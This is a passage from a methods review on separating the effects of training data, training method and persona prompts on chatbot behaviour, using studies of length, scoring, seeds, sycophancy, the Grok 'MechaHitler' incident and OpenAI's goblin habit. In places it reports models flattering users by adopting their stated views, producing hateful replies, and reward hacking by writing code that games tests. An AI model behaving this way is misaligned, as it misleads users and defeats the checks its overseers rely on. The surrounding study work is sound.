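### Length, answer format and refusals

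RLHF often makes responses longer, and a longer response has more room for a joke or a compliment. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-weight models with RLHF on three datasets. On one of them, WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To compare responses of similar length, they sorted them into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain in reward within each bin. This left only 2% of the original gain on WebGPT, and 27% and 53% on the other two datasets. They then trained with a reward for length alone. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF.

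Matching on length, however, shows only how much of the difference would remain at equal length. If training makes responses longer and the extra length brings extra flattery, users still get that flattery, so the overall difference is real too. A study should report both the overall and the matched difference. A measure that seems to be about something else can also reflect length. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tried several measures of repetitive looping and found that all of them mostly tracked length.

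Answer format can distort scores even more. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The same responses scored 10.69% under a strict rule that accepts an answer only in the required format, and 62.9% under a flexible rule that also finds answers written in other ways. Li calls this starting checkpoint the base model, but its developers had already tuned it.

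| 3B model | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.69% | 62.93% |
| After SFT | 18.04% | 44.28% |
| After DPO | 16.45% | 42.91% |

SFT raised accuracy by 7 points under the strict rule and lowered it by 19 points under the flexible rule. Together, these results suggest that the model learned to put its answers where the strict rule requires them but got fewer problems right. Either score alone would give an incomplete account of what the training did.

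Models trained with RLVR on mathematics often improve on multiple-choice tests in other subjects too, and Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of this published gain comes from format. Lyu took four pairs of 7-billion-weight models from before and after such training and scored their outputs twice, once with answer extractors from public code and once with an extractor that finds a stated answer anywhere in the output. With the second extractor, 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors disappeared. The models had already been stating their answers in plain text, and training moved those answers into the box that the public extractors check first. In a 32-billion-weight pair with another training recipe, however, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds any answer in the untrained model's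 output, and scoring the stored outputs again with a second extractor, none of which requires new training.

A measurement error caused by the answer format can recur across many repetitions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a 3-point loss in commonsense reasoning in all 12 tuned models, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same questions with a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

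The measured rate of a behavior depends on whether refusals are counted in the denominator. Suppose one model mocks the user in 20 of 100 responses and never refuses, while another mocks the user in 12 and refuses 40. The second model's rate is 12% of all responses, but 20% of the responses that answer the question, the same as the first model's. Dropping the refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, because the 40 refused prompts may be the ones most likely to provoke mockery. Refusals and broken text should each have their own column, so that readers can see whether a behavior became rarer because the model's manner changed or because it answered fewer prompts.

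### Prompting a base model

Base models have had little or no training on chat templates. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base output gibberish. Even when a base model can handle a template, the choice of template greatly affects its scores. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics tests with one template and 24.2% with another. The 7B version scored 0.0% with the first template.

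Researchers therefore often give a base model a few worked examples before the question, and give the tuned model the question alone. *ListQA* (2026) does so because a wrong answer to a bare question could reflect either missing knowledge or a failure to understand the requested format. But the examples are extra context, and polite ones can work much like a persona prompt. The examples may also solve only part of the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the Gemma 2 9B base model by 20 to 54 points, yet at most 22% of its responses had the numbered reasoning steps needed for the experiment.

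Using the same prompt for both models can also skew the comparison. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave base models the same prompts as their trained counterparts for fairness. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave every model the same sentence to complete. Because this can put tuned models at a disadvantage, it retested 21 of them with questions in their own templates.

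Comparisons are better when they vary the model and the prompt format separately. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on how well they predicted people's decisions in repeated games such as bargaining. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models used plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both used the chat template. The base models kept their advantage when the formats matched, but the usual comparison made it look larger.

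Maczan tested three of the four combinations of model (base or tuned) and prompt format (plain text or chat template). Base models with plain text gave disclaimers in 12% of responses to questions about themselves, tuned models with plain text in 36%, and tuned models with the chat template in 53%. The usual comparison, between the first and last of these, would give a tuning effect of 41 points, but 17 of those points appeared only when Maczan added the template. Maczan did not test base models with the template, so the interaction between tuning and the template can't be calculated.

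A chat template can also insert a system message when the researcher has not written one. Lyu notes that the default message for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an instruction to put the final answer in a box. Anyone testing a model "without a persona prompt" should print the full text the model receives to check for such a message.

### One trained model is one observation

Suppose the developer in the mockery example collects 10,000 responses from each of the two tuned models. These responses give a very precise estimate of each model's mockery rate, but they don't show how much that rate would change if the developer repeated either training run with a new seed. Because each arm has only one training run, the experiment has one observation per arm for testing a claim about the training data.

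Four sources of noise affect the result.

| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Response sampling | The random choice of tokens | More responses per prompt |
| Test prompts | Which questions the test includes | More prompts, the same ones for every arm |
| Tuning seed | The order of examples and the starting values of any added weights | More tuning runs |
| Pretraining run | The base model's starting weights and the order of its text | More base models, each pretrained separately |

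If a model answers $n$ prompts $k$ times each, the variance of its measured rate is roughly

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}} + \sigma^2_{\text{tuning}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{nk}.$$

Only the last two terms, from prompts and sampling, shrink as the test grows. With a mockery rate of 20% and one response to each of 500 prompts, their combined standard error is 1.8 points. With 10,000 prompts, it falls to 0.4 points. If repeated tuning runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a longer test doesn't reduce it. Sampling more responses to the same prompts helps even less than adding prompts, because it doesn't reduce the variation between prompts. Maczan sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, but the results on self-reference still depend on ten prompts.

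Kirouane and Petrocheilos tuned models to reason in Greek, saw no improvement in accuracy, and built five more training corpora to try to raise it. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had inferred from single runs. They could not have predicted it from the usual margin of error for a test of that size, which is 3.4 points either way.

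Other measurements of the same three models varied by different amounts. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Researchers therefore can't use the noise in accuracy to estimate the noise in tone, or the reverse.

The two arms of a comparison may not be equally noisy. *PRIOR* (2026) trained models with GRPO three times from each of two starting checkpoints and found a standard deviation of 0.19 points for one checkpoint and 1.08 for the other. On one task in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three runs of one method ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while the runs of each of two other methods stayed within 1.6 points.

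A single training run is enough for some purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts one run for measuring speed, if the researcher repeats the timing, but not for showing a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning. A single checkpoint is also enough for a claim about that checkpoint, such as how it responds to a different system prompt.

Repeating only the last training stage does not measure the variation that comes from earlier stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation, because its final-stage runs all began from one checkpoint. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) attributed 49% of the variance in refusal rates across 150 small models to the pretraining data (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16% to 59%) and 19% to the tuning seed (11% to 37%).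 These intervals overlap, so the order of the three remains uncertain. Most researchers can't afford to pretrain several base models, but they can still compare two tuning datasets on one base model if they limit the conclusion to that model or repeat the comparison on others.

### When different seeds give the same run

Researchers also have to check that changing the seed affects the results. Li compared eight training methods, several of them at four model sizes, and at first found that most gave exactly the same accuracy with every seed. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 51.18% with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

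The standard deviation was zero because of a default setting in PyTorch, a common software library for training neural networks. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which decides the order of the training examples, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another number, and Li's program did not. All three runs therefore went through the same examples in the same order and made identical changes to the weights. A reader who saw only the standard deviation might have mistaken DPO for a very stable method.

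After the repair, DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22% with the same three seeds, all below its original score. SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, had scored 43.44% before the repair. Its new runs scored 36.85%, 38.06% and 41.09%, so the original score was almost 5 points above their average.

Comparing the final losses or the order of the first few examples across seeds can quickly catch this error. In Li's separate test of DPO and 19 variants, with five seeds each, 12 of the 20 methods still had identical final losses across all five seeds, so the five runs of each of those methods can't safely be counted as independent observations.

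The largest standard deviation that Li reports after the repair is 2.01 points, for DPO on the 3B model. It comes from only two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li divided the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than that, as is usual for a sample, gives 2.84 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference that a researcher wants to detect. The number of runs per arm is approximately

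$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With Li's figure of 2.01 for $\sigma$ and a difference of 3 points, the formula gives $2 \times (2.80 \times 2.01/3)^2 \approx 7.04$, which rounds up to 8 runs per arm, or 16 in total. The required number of runs grows with the square of $\sigma$.

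| Source of the estimate | $\sigma$ in points | Runs per arm to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Li, five methods at 1.5B, pooled | 1.46 | 4 |
| Li, DPO at 3B, as reported | 2.01 | 8 |
| The same two runs, dividing by $n-1$ | 2.84 | 15 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, three runs | 4.4 | 34 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small, and adding one run per arm roughly corrects this. The bigger problem is that a few runs give a very imprecise estimate of $\sigma$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points around their estimate of 4.4. The same calculation for Li's two runs gives an interval of 1.3 to about 91 points, too wide to provide a useful upper limit. Pooling the spread over several arms, as in the first row, gives a steadier estimate if the arms are about equally noisy.

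An interaction between two training factors takes more runs to detect than a difference between two cells, because its estimate combines four cells and so has twice the variance. With $\sigma = 2.01$, detecting a 3-point interaction takes 15 runs in each cell, or 60 altogether. A persona prompt added at the time of use takes fewer training runs to study, since a researcher can test every trained model both with and without it.

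### Correcting for many comparisons

At a 5% significance level, one comparison in twenty will look significant on average when there is no difference. Li compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO. If the tests were independent and no variant differed from DPO, the chance of at least one false positive would be 62%. The tests share a control group, so the true chance differs somewhat, but it is still above 5%.

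The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.12 points above DPO with a p-value of 0.013. This difference would be significant as a single planned comparison, but it is not significant after the correction. Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result, is never stricter than Bonferroni and gives the same result here.

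Failing the test does not show that ORPO and DPO perform equally well, because five runs per arm could easily miss a real advantage of 3 or 4 points. Li states that five runs per arm give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. By the formula above, the difference must be about two standard deviations, or roughly 4.5 points for DPO in that experiment, and the stricter threshold requires an even larger one.

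The number of tests should include every comparison that could have become the main result. A researcher who tries three definitions of flattery, two judges and four checkpoints has made 24 comparisons, even if the paper reports only one. Choosing the main measure before training avoids most of the penalty for multiple tests. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote down their predictions, and how large an effect would count as success, before their reinforcement-learning stage. They reported that one result, a 9.1-point rise in how often the model obeyed an instruction to think in English, was smaller than their threshold for success.

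## Testing a persona prompt while the weights stay fixed

A persona prompt is the easiest of the three factors to test because changing it requires no training. The developer in the mockery example can send one checkpoint the same questions under different system prompts, and neither the training data nor the training method can explain a difference between the responses. But besides describing a character, a persona prompt lengthens the context, may replace a default prompt, and uses one of many possible wordings. Any of these could also change the responses.

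### The six prompts

| System prompt | Example | What the comparison with the persona rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before the user's question | That the model mocks users just as often without a persona |
| Default | Whatever the product or chat template normally supplies | That the effect comes from losing the default, such as an instruction to be polite |
| Neutral text | A passage about ocean currents, as long as the persona | That any text of this length has the same effect |
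| Persona | A sarcastic schoolteacher | (The reference for the other five) |
| Paraphrases | The same schoolteacher in ten other wordings | That one phrase produces the effect |
| One trait changed | The same schoolteacher, now kind instead of sarcastic | That the rest of the description, such as the profession, produces the effect |

The developer fixes the checkpoint, the sampling settings and the test questions, turns off search and memory, and saves the full text the model receives in each arm. The developer then runs every question in every arm, in random order and with a new conversation each time. If a provider updates the model partway through, the random order spreads the change over all the arms. Running one arm twice shows how much the rate varies when nothing has changed. If the product would add the persona to its default prompt rather than replace that prompt, the developer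 should also test the combination in a separate arm.

Including the neutral text can change the conclusion. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) gave ten models 110 choices between two short options and measured how closely each model's choices matched its own earlier ones, with 1 meaning identical. When the models repeated the choices under the same generic prompt, they scored 0.979. The score fell to 0.918 when the system prompt was a description the model had written of itself. Unrelated prose of the same nominal length also moved the models away from their earlier choices, on average only modestly less than the self-description did. Without that comparison, nearly all of the drop would have looked like an effect of the self-description.

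*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a simulated financial agent with one of three personas. When the persona's instructions appeared only at the start, the measured probability of the intended persona was 66.5%. Repeating them at every step raised it to 87.3%, while repeating regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position had little effect (62.7%). The effect of repetition on the agents' behavior needs to be estimated separately for each persona, because it went in opposite directions for different personas and a test on all three together found no significant difference (p = 0.890).

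Paraphrases matter for the same reason as training seeds, because a single wording is one observation of the character, however many responses the developer collects. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 persona attributes shifted models' answers. In all six deployed models they checked, relationships fitted under one wording predicted the effects under a new wording less well than relationships fitted to the new wording did. The default prompt also needs paraphrases, because a persona effect has to exceed the variation that rewording the default produces. Babu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth that compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that the personas produced more variation.

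The first arm is hard to set up because leaving out the system message can cause the chat template to insert a default one, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a commercial product, an outsider may be unable to remove the default or even read it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, relays a user's report that xAI's chatbot Grok 4 Heavy has measures to hide its system prompt. In such a product, a tester can only add a persona to an unknown prompt.

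### Selective control

Changing one trait in a prompt may change more than that trait in the responses. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines selective control as a prompt change that shifts the intended behavior and leaves the others alone. In one example, the prompt describes a simulated user as either liking or disliking risk. This trait should affect whether the user takes on a sales region with variable or stable sales, but not whether they choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one, at least when the prompt already specifies their taste in colors.

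Each prompt had three versions. The first left out the color preference, the second specified one, such as a strong preference for muted finishes, and the third specified that the user had no consistent preference. The third is the hardest to pass. A model can pass the second by always picking the pewter case, however it handles the risk trait. To pass the third, it must keep the same split between the cases when the user's attitude to risk changes, though the split need not be even.

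For two options, they measured the absolute difference between the probabilities of choosing tangerine under the two risk personas and counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. The ranges in each row below cover five open-weight models.

| Test set | Shifts with a stated direction | Shifts with stated neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 477 synthetic decision settings | 0% to 3.6% | 37.7% to 76.3% |
| 160 separately written questions | At most 1 in 320 comparisons per model | 51% to 81% |

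Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The risk trait kept its full effect on the risk questions under stated neutrality, so the models were still responding to the persona. The percentages depend on the 0.15 cutoff. The size of the gap also varied a lot by subject, and two models hardly shifted on a choice between red and blue.

An irrelevant detail can distort the measured effect of a persona. In 60 investment questions, the prompt said that the user had no color preference and that the brochure colors were random. With a vivid label on the riskier fund and a muted one on the safer fund, the risk persona raised the probability of choosing the riskier fund by 95.0 percentage points, averaged over five models. Swapping the labels reduced the effect to 69.5 points. Three models account for this 25.5-point difference, and in the other two the difference was near zero or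 slightly negative. Asking the models about the persona would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B reported the neutral color preference correctly at least 97% of the time and still showed large differences.

To locate the cause, Ren and colleagues blocked the attention connections (the links through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones) between the description of the risk trait and the point where the model compares the options. This cut the unwanted shifts by 72.1% to 87.8%. But the trait's intended effect depends on the same connections, and blocking all of them left only about 3% of that effect. Adding detailed backstories for the simulated users did not solve the problem either, as 40.5% to 71.1% of the decision settings still shifted. Stating a direction in the prompt worked, but it gives the simulated user a preference that the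 experimenter may not want. In Qwen3-32B, one such preference also weakened the risk trait's intended effect by 18%.

If the last arm replaces "sarcastic" with "kind" in the schoolteacher prompt and mockery falls from 60% to 20%, the change of word caused the fall, because nothing else in the input changed. It is less certain that sarcasm itself was responsible, since the kind teacher may also write shorter answers or correct fewer mistakes. The developer should score those behaviors too.

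### Reversing a stated preference

When a trait has an opposite, reversing it in the prompt is a stronger test than removing it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to profiles of the user instead of characters for the model to play. One profile described a committed pragmatist who finds German Idealism deliberately obscure. Asked to evaluate Hegel's place in philosophy, GPT-5.4 granted his influence but called his reputation inflated, and explicitly referred to the user's preference. When the researchers reversed preferences of this kind and kept the questions the same, the verdict flipped in 94.8% of responses.

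In a different test from the same paper, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had already produced sycophantic responses and tried them under 20 personalization conditions. They called a question generic if at least 75% of the profiles produced sycophancy, and profile-specific if at most 25% did. They classified 57.8% of the questions as generic, 5.5% as profile-specific and 36.7% as in between. The low profile-specific share does not contradict the earlier result, because the two tests are different.

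Suppose a model praises Hegel to his admirers and belittles him to his critics. All of these responses are sycophantic, so the question counts as generic, even though the profile determined what the model said about Hegel. A model that sided with every user on every question would score 100% on the reversal test and 0% on profile-specificity. The stated preference therefore decides which side the model takes, while the tendency to take the user's side appears under most profiles. Adding a profile increased sycophancy in all 13 models tested, but neither test shows how training produced the tendency.

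### Expert personas and accuracy

People often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert, to get better answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9 models and 27 tasks with checkable answers. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Irrelevant details were more harmful, and giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This measure uses the worst result among twelve names or six colors, so it overstates the effect of a typical one, but a regression over all the personas also showed a significant average drop.

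*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas did not reliably improve performance on difficult academic questions, and that personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often reduced it. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that even expert personas reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) found a much smaller effect from changing a single token, so that the prompt described, for example, a good student or a bad one. In a model with 1 billion weights, negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.0027 relative to positive ones, a difference that is statistically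 clear but hardly noticeable in use.

These experiments used different models, tests and persona lengths, so they don't settle whether expert personas help or hurt accuracy on average, but they give little reason to expect a large gain. Effects on manner and refusals can be much larger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Testing whether the persona increases only refusals of attacks would also require counting refusals of harmless requests.

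Hu and colleagues also compared matching expert personas with random ones. In models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and STEM, and the matching expert had almost no advantage over a random persona. They attribute the gains to the extra context, which is plausible, but the gains could also come from having any persona at all. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with neutral text of the same length.

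### How tuning changes dependence on the prompt

A model that has learned a particular character needs less description of it. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained three large models on transcripts of real judges, school board members and councillors, then had the models simulate meetings. Before this training, a classifier accepted 26% to 38% of the generated remarks as the intended speaker's, depending on the model. Afterwards, it accepted 51% to 58%. When the system prompt was removed or left out the speaker's profile, the models not trained on the transcripts resembled the speaker much less and often produced generic summaries. The trained models depended less on the prompt and often did better with short ones.

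This result doesn't extend to ordinary chat tuning, which teaches a model to follow whatever description it receives. Zhou and colleagues compared seven pairs of models before and after general tuning. The average effect of a persona attribute after tuning was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size before. In OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three kinds of task. The effects are measured in log-odds, so a model that became more confident about every answer would also show an increase. Still, a developer can't assume that a tuned model will ignore a persona prompt, or that a prompt tested on the base model will have the same effect after tuning.

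### When the behavior survives without the prompt

Suppose the developer removes the sarcastic persona and the model still mocks users in 20% of responses. If the context contains only the user's question, that behavior comes from the weights, but the test can't show how it got there. The model may have learned to mock users from the ridiculing replies in the training data, RLHF may have amplified a small tendency in the base model, or the base model may have mocked people at that rate all along. The developer may also have used a persona prompt during training and dropped it afterward. Separating these possibilities requires training other models.

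As with training runs, a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the prompt has no effect, so the developer should report the interval around the difference and the largest effect that interval allows. A prompt may also appear to have no effect because the behavior has no room to change. The reasoning models in the study by Hu and colleagues refused none of the attacks under any persona, which the researchers attribute to training that had destroyed the models' earlier safety tuning. That result doesn't show that safety personas are useless in other models.

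If mockery instead disappears when the persona prompt is removed, the prompt was necessary for it in that model. But the weights still determined how the model responded to the prompt, so another model could receive the same prompt and stay polite.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

In early July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed instructions in the context and said it had tested them. According to the company's statement, reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 caused the system to append a set of outdated instructions. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. the next day and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

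In a passage of the statement that Willison also quotes, xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behavior to three lines. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to match the hateful posts already in a thread. xAI deleted the appended instructions and replayed the threads that had triggered the responses to confirm the problem was gone.

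This is the right kind of test, but the statement doesn't give response rates, the number of threads or the combinations tried. If the model was unchanged, new weights did not cause the behavior to begin that night, but that doesn't explain why this model praised Hitler when given those lines. xAI reports no test of the same lines on another model.

xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt only days before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on July 8 that the new prompt told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. PolitiFact notes a second addition, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the Hitler responses to that instruction, while xAI's statement blames the appended lines. To separate the two,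 a tester would switch the public addition and the appended lines on and off independently, and run all four combinations on both hateful and ordinary threads.

Outsiders could do part of this, because xAI made both texts public. In a similar test, described by The Decoder, New York Times reporters used xAI's API to ask 41 political questions under Grok's past system prompts. They also tested a business version without the public bot's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts influenced Grok's politics. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by July 11, the updates had moved answers in both directions, more than half to the right and about a third to the left.

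Outsiders could not confirm that the API ran the same weights as the bot on X, or that the bot received the texts in the order and form that xAI described. They also could not rerun xAI's ablations without its set of threads. Deleting the instructions would not have emptied the context, which can also include search results. According to xAI's explanation of a later problem, which Willison quotes in a July 15 post, Grok 4 searched the internet when users asked for its surname and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler".

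## When a persona is part of training

Deleting a persona prompt does not undo its effect on training. The developer in the mockery example could have a model write 10,000 replies as a sarcastic schoolteacher, then run SFT on them without the schoolteacher prompt. The persona and the data would both cause the resulting mockery, because the persona prompt shaped the data.

A persona prompt can shape the responses used for training, stay in the context of the training examples, or determine the reward when developers score responses on how well they fit the character. Researchers can separate some of these effects by training on the same responses with and without the prompt in the context, or by keeping the prompt and replacing the responses. They can't separate the effect of the persona that generated the responses from the effect of the responses themselves, because that persona affects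 the tuned model only through those responses.

### OpenAI's goblins

All of these routes appear in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its account of why its models kept mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that creature words were especially common for users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

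Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

This is a correlation, because users choose their own persona. People who pick Nerdy may ask more questions about fantasy games, which often include goblins. Only a huge difference in topics could explain a factor of 78, but measuring the size of the prompt's own effect requires sending the same questions with and without it.

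To look for a cause in training, OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favored responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the topic as an explanation, but the responses with creature words may also have been more playful in other ways. A direct test would replace only the word "goblin" with an ordinary word and score the response again. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much the creature words raised the reward.

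The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI tracked creature words during training both with and without the prompt. Their use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they would also have risen from 1 to about 2 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, and the comparison avoids the problem of users choosing their persona. But both trends come from the same training, and anything else in it that favored creature words would have raised both.

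The habit could also spread through the training data, because developers reuse a model's responses as SFT examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This before-and-after comparison is the closest the account comes to an experiment, but it has no control group. If the Nerdy users had switched to the other settings and seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else using those settings, the shares above would imply a drop of about 66%.

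GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. A Nerdy prompt at the time of use can't explain that difference. The reused responses are an obvious possible cause, but the two models differ in other ways too. OpenAI has since removed the reward that favored goblins and has filtered creature words out of the training data. If a later model doesn't mention goblins, that won't show which change was needed.

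An ablation could settle this. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy training, experimenters would run reinforcement learning with the original reward and with a version that neither rewards nor penalizes creature words. They would then run SFT on copies of each resulting model, using the reused responses for some and a filtered set of the same size for others. Running several seeds per combination, and testing with and without the Nerdy prompt, could show whether goblins spread during reinforcement learning, during SFT or only after both. Both models would need the same saved SFT datasets. If each model generated its own, the one trained with the neutral reward would produce fewer goblins to reuse, so the reward and the SFT data would again change together.

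### A controlled goblin experiment

OpenAI has not published such an ablation. The closest open experiment is by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They gave Qwen3-4B the opening line of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, had it answer questions from the Tülu 3 SFT data, and kept the responses that mentioned a goblin. They then ran SFT on these responses under various system prompts. In one test, they first trained some models on goblin responses without a system prompt.

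| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona prompt kept the habit almost entirely within that persona. After the earlier training, the same step raised goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. How the persona training affected ordinary conversations depended on what the model had already learned. The third model also had twice as many rounds of goblin training as the second, so a model trained for two rounds under the persona prompt would be a useful control.

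Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model's default persona, the one it shows without special instructions, also influences its behavior under every other persona. Training under a prompt that produces a persona close to the default should then change this shared influence, so the trained behavior should spread to many other prompts. To test this, they trained 120 models, covering four behaviors, 15 system prompts and two starting models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. After training, they measured how much more often the behavior appeared under the training prompt than under others. This difference tended to be larger for prompts that had moved the activations farther, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

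They also reduced the distance by training a model to respond under the playful mentor prompt as it would with no system prompt. Habits later trained under the mentor prompt spread more to other prompts. For reward hacking, which means writing code that games the tests instead of solving the problem, the gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default explains the spread of some habits much better than others.

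The goblin results come from SFT, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began in reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO under a programmer prompt, reward hacking reached 49.8% under that prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. Penalizing changes to the model's responses under the default prompt cut all three rates to 0.2% or less and kept most of the accuracy gain. Adding the same penalty to Nerdy training could test whether goblins still spread.

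### Training a character on purpose

The sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama that declined to help with buying steroids, described at the start, came from a recipe that deliberately turns a persona prompt into data. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, began by writing a "constitution" for each of 11 personas, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona, for instance, is not afraid to tease gently. Training then had two stages:

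1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student model answered the same prompts without it. The teacher's answers became the chosen responses and the student's the rejected ones, and the student trained on these pairs with DPO.
2. The student then wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character, such as a biography in the style of Wikipedia, and 2,000 conversations with itself. It trained on these texts with SFT.

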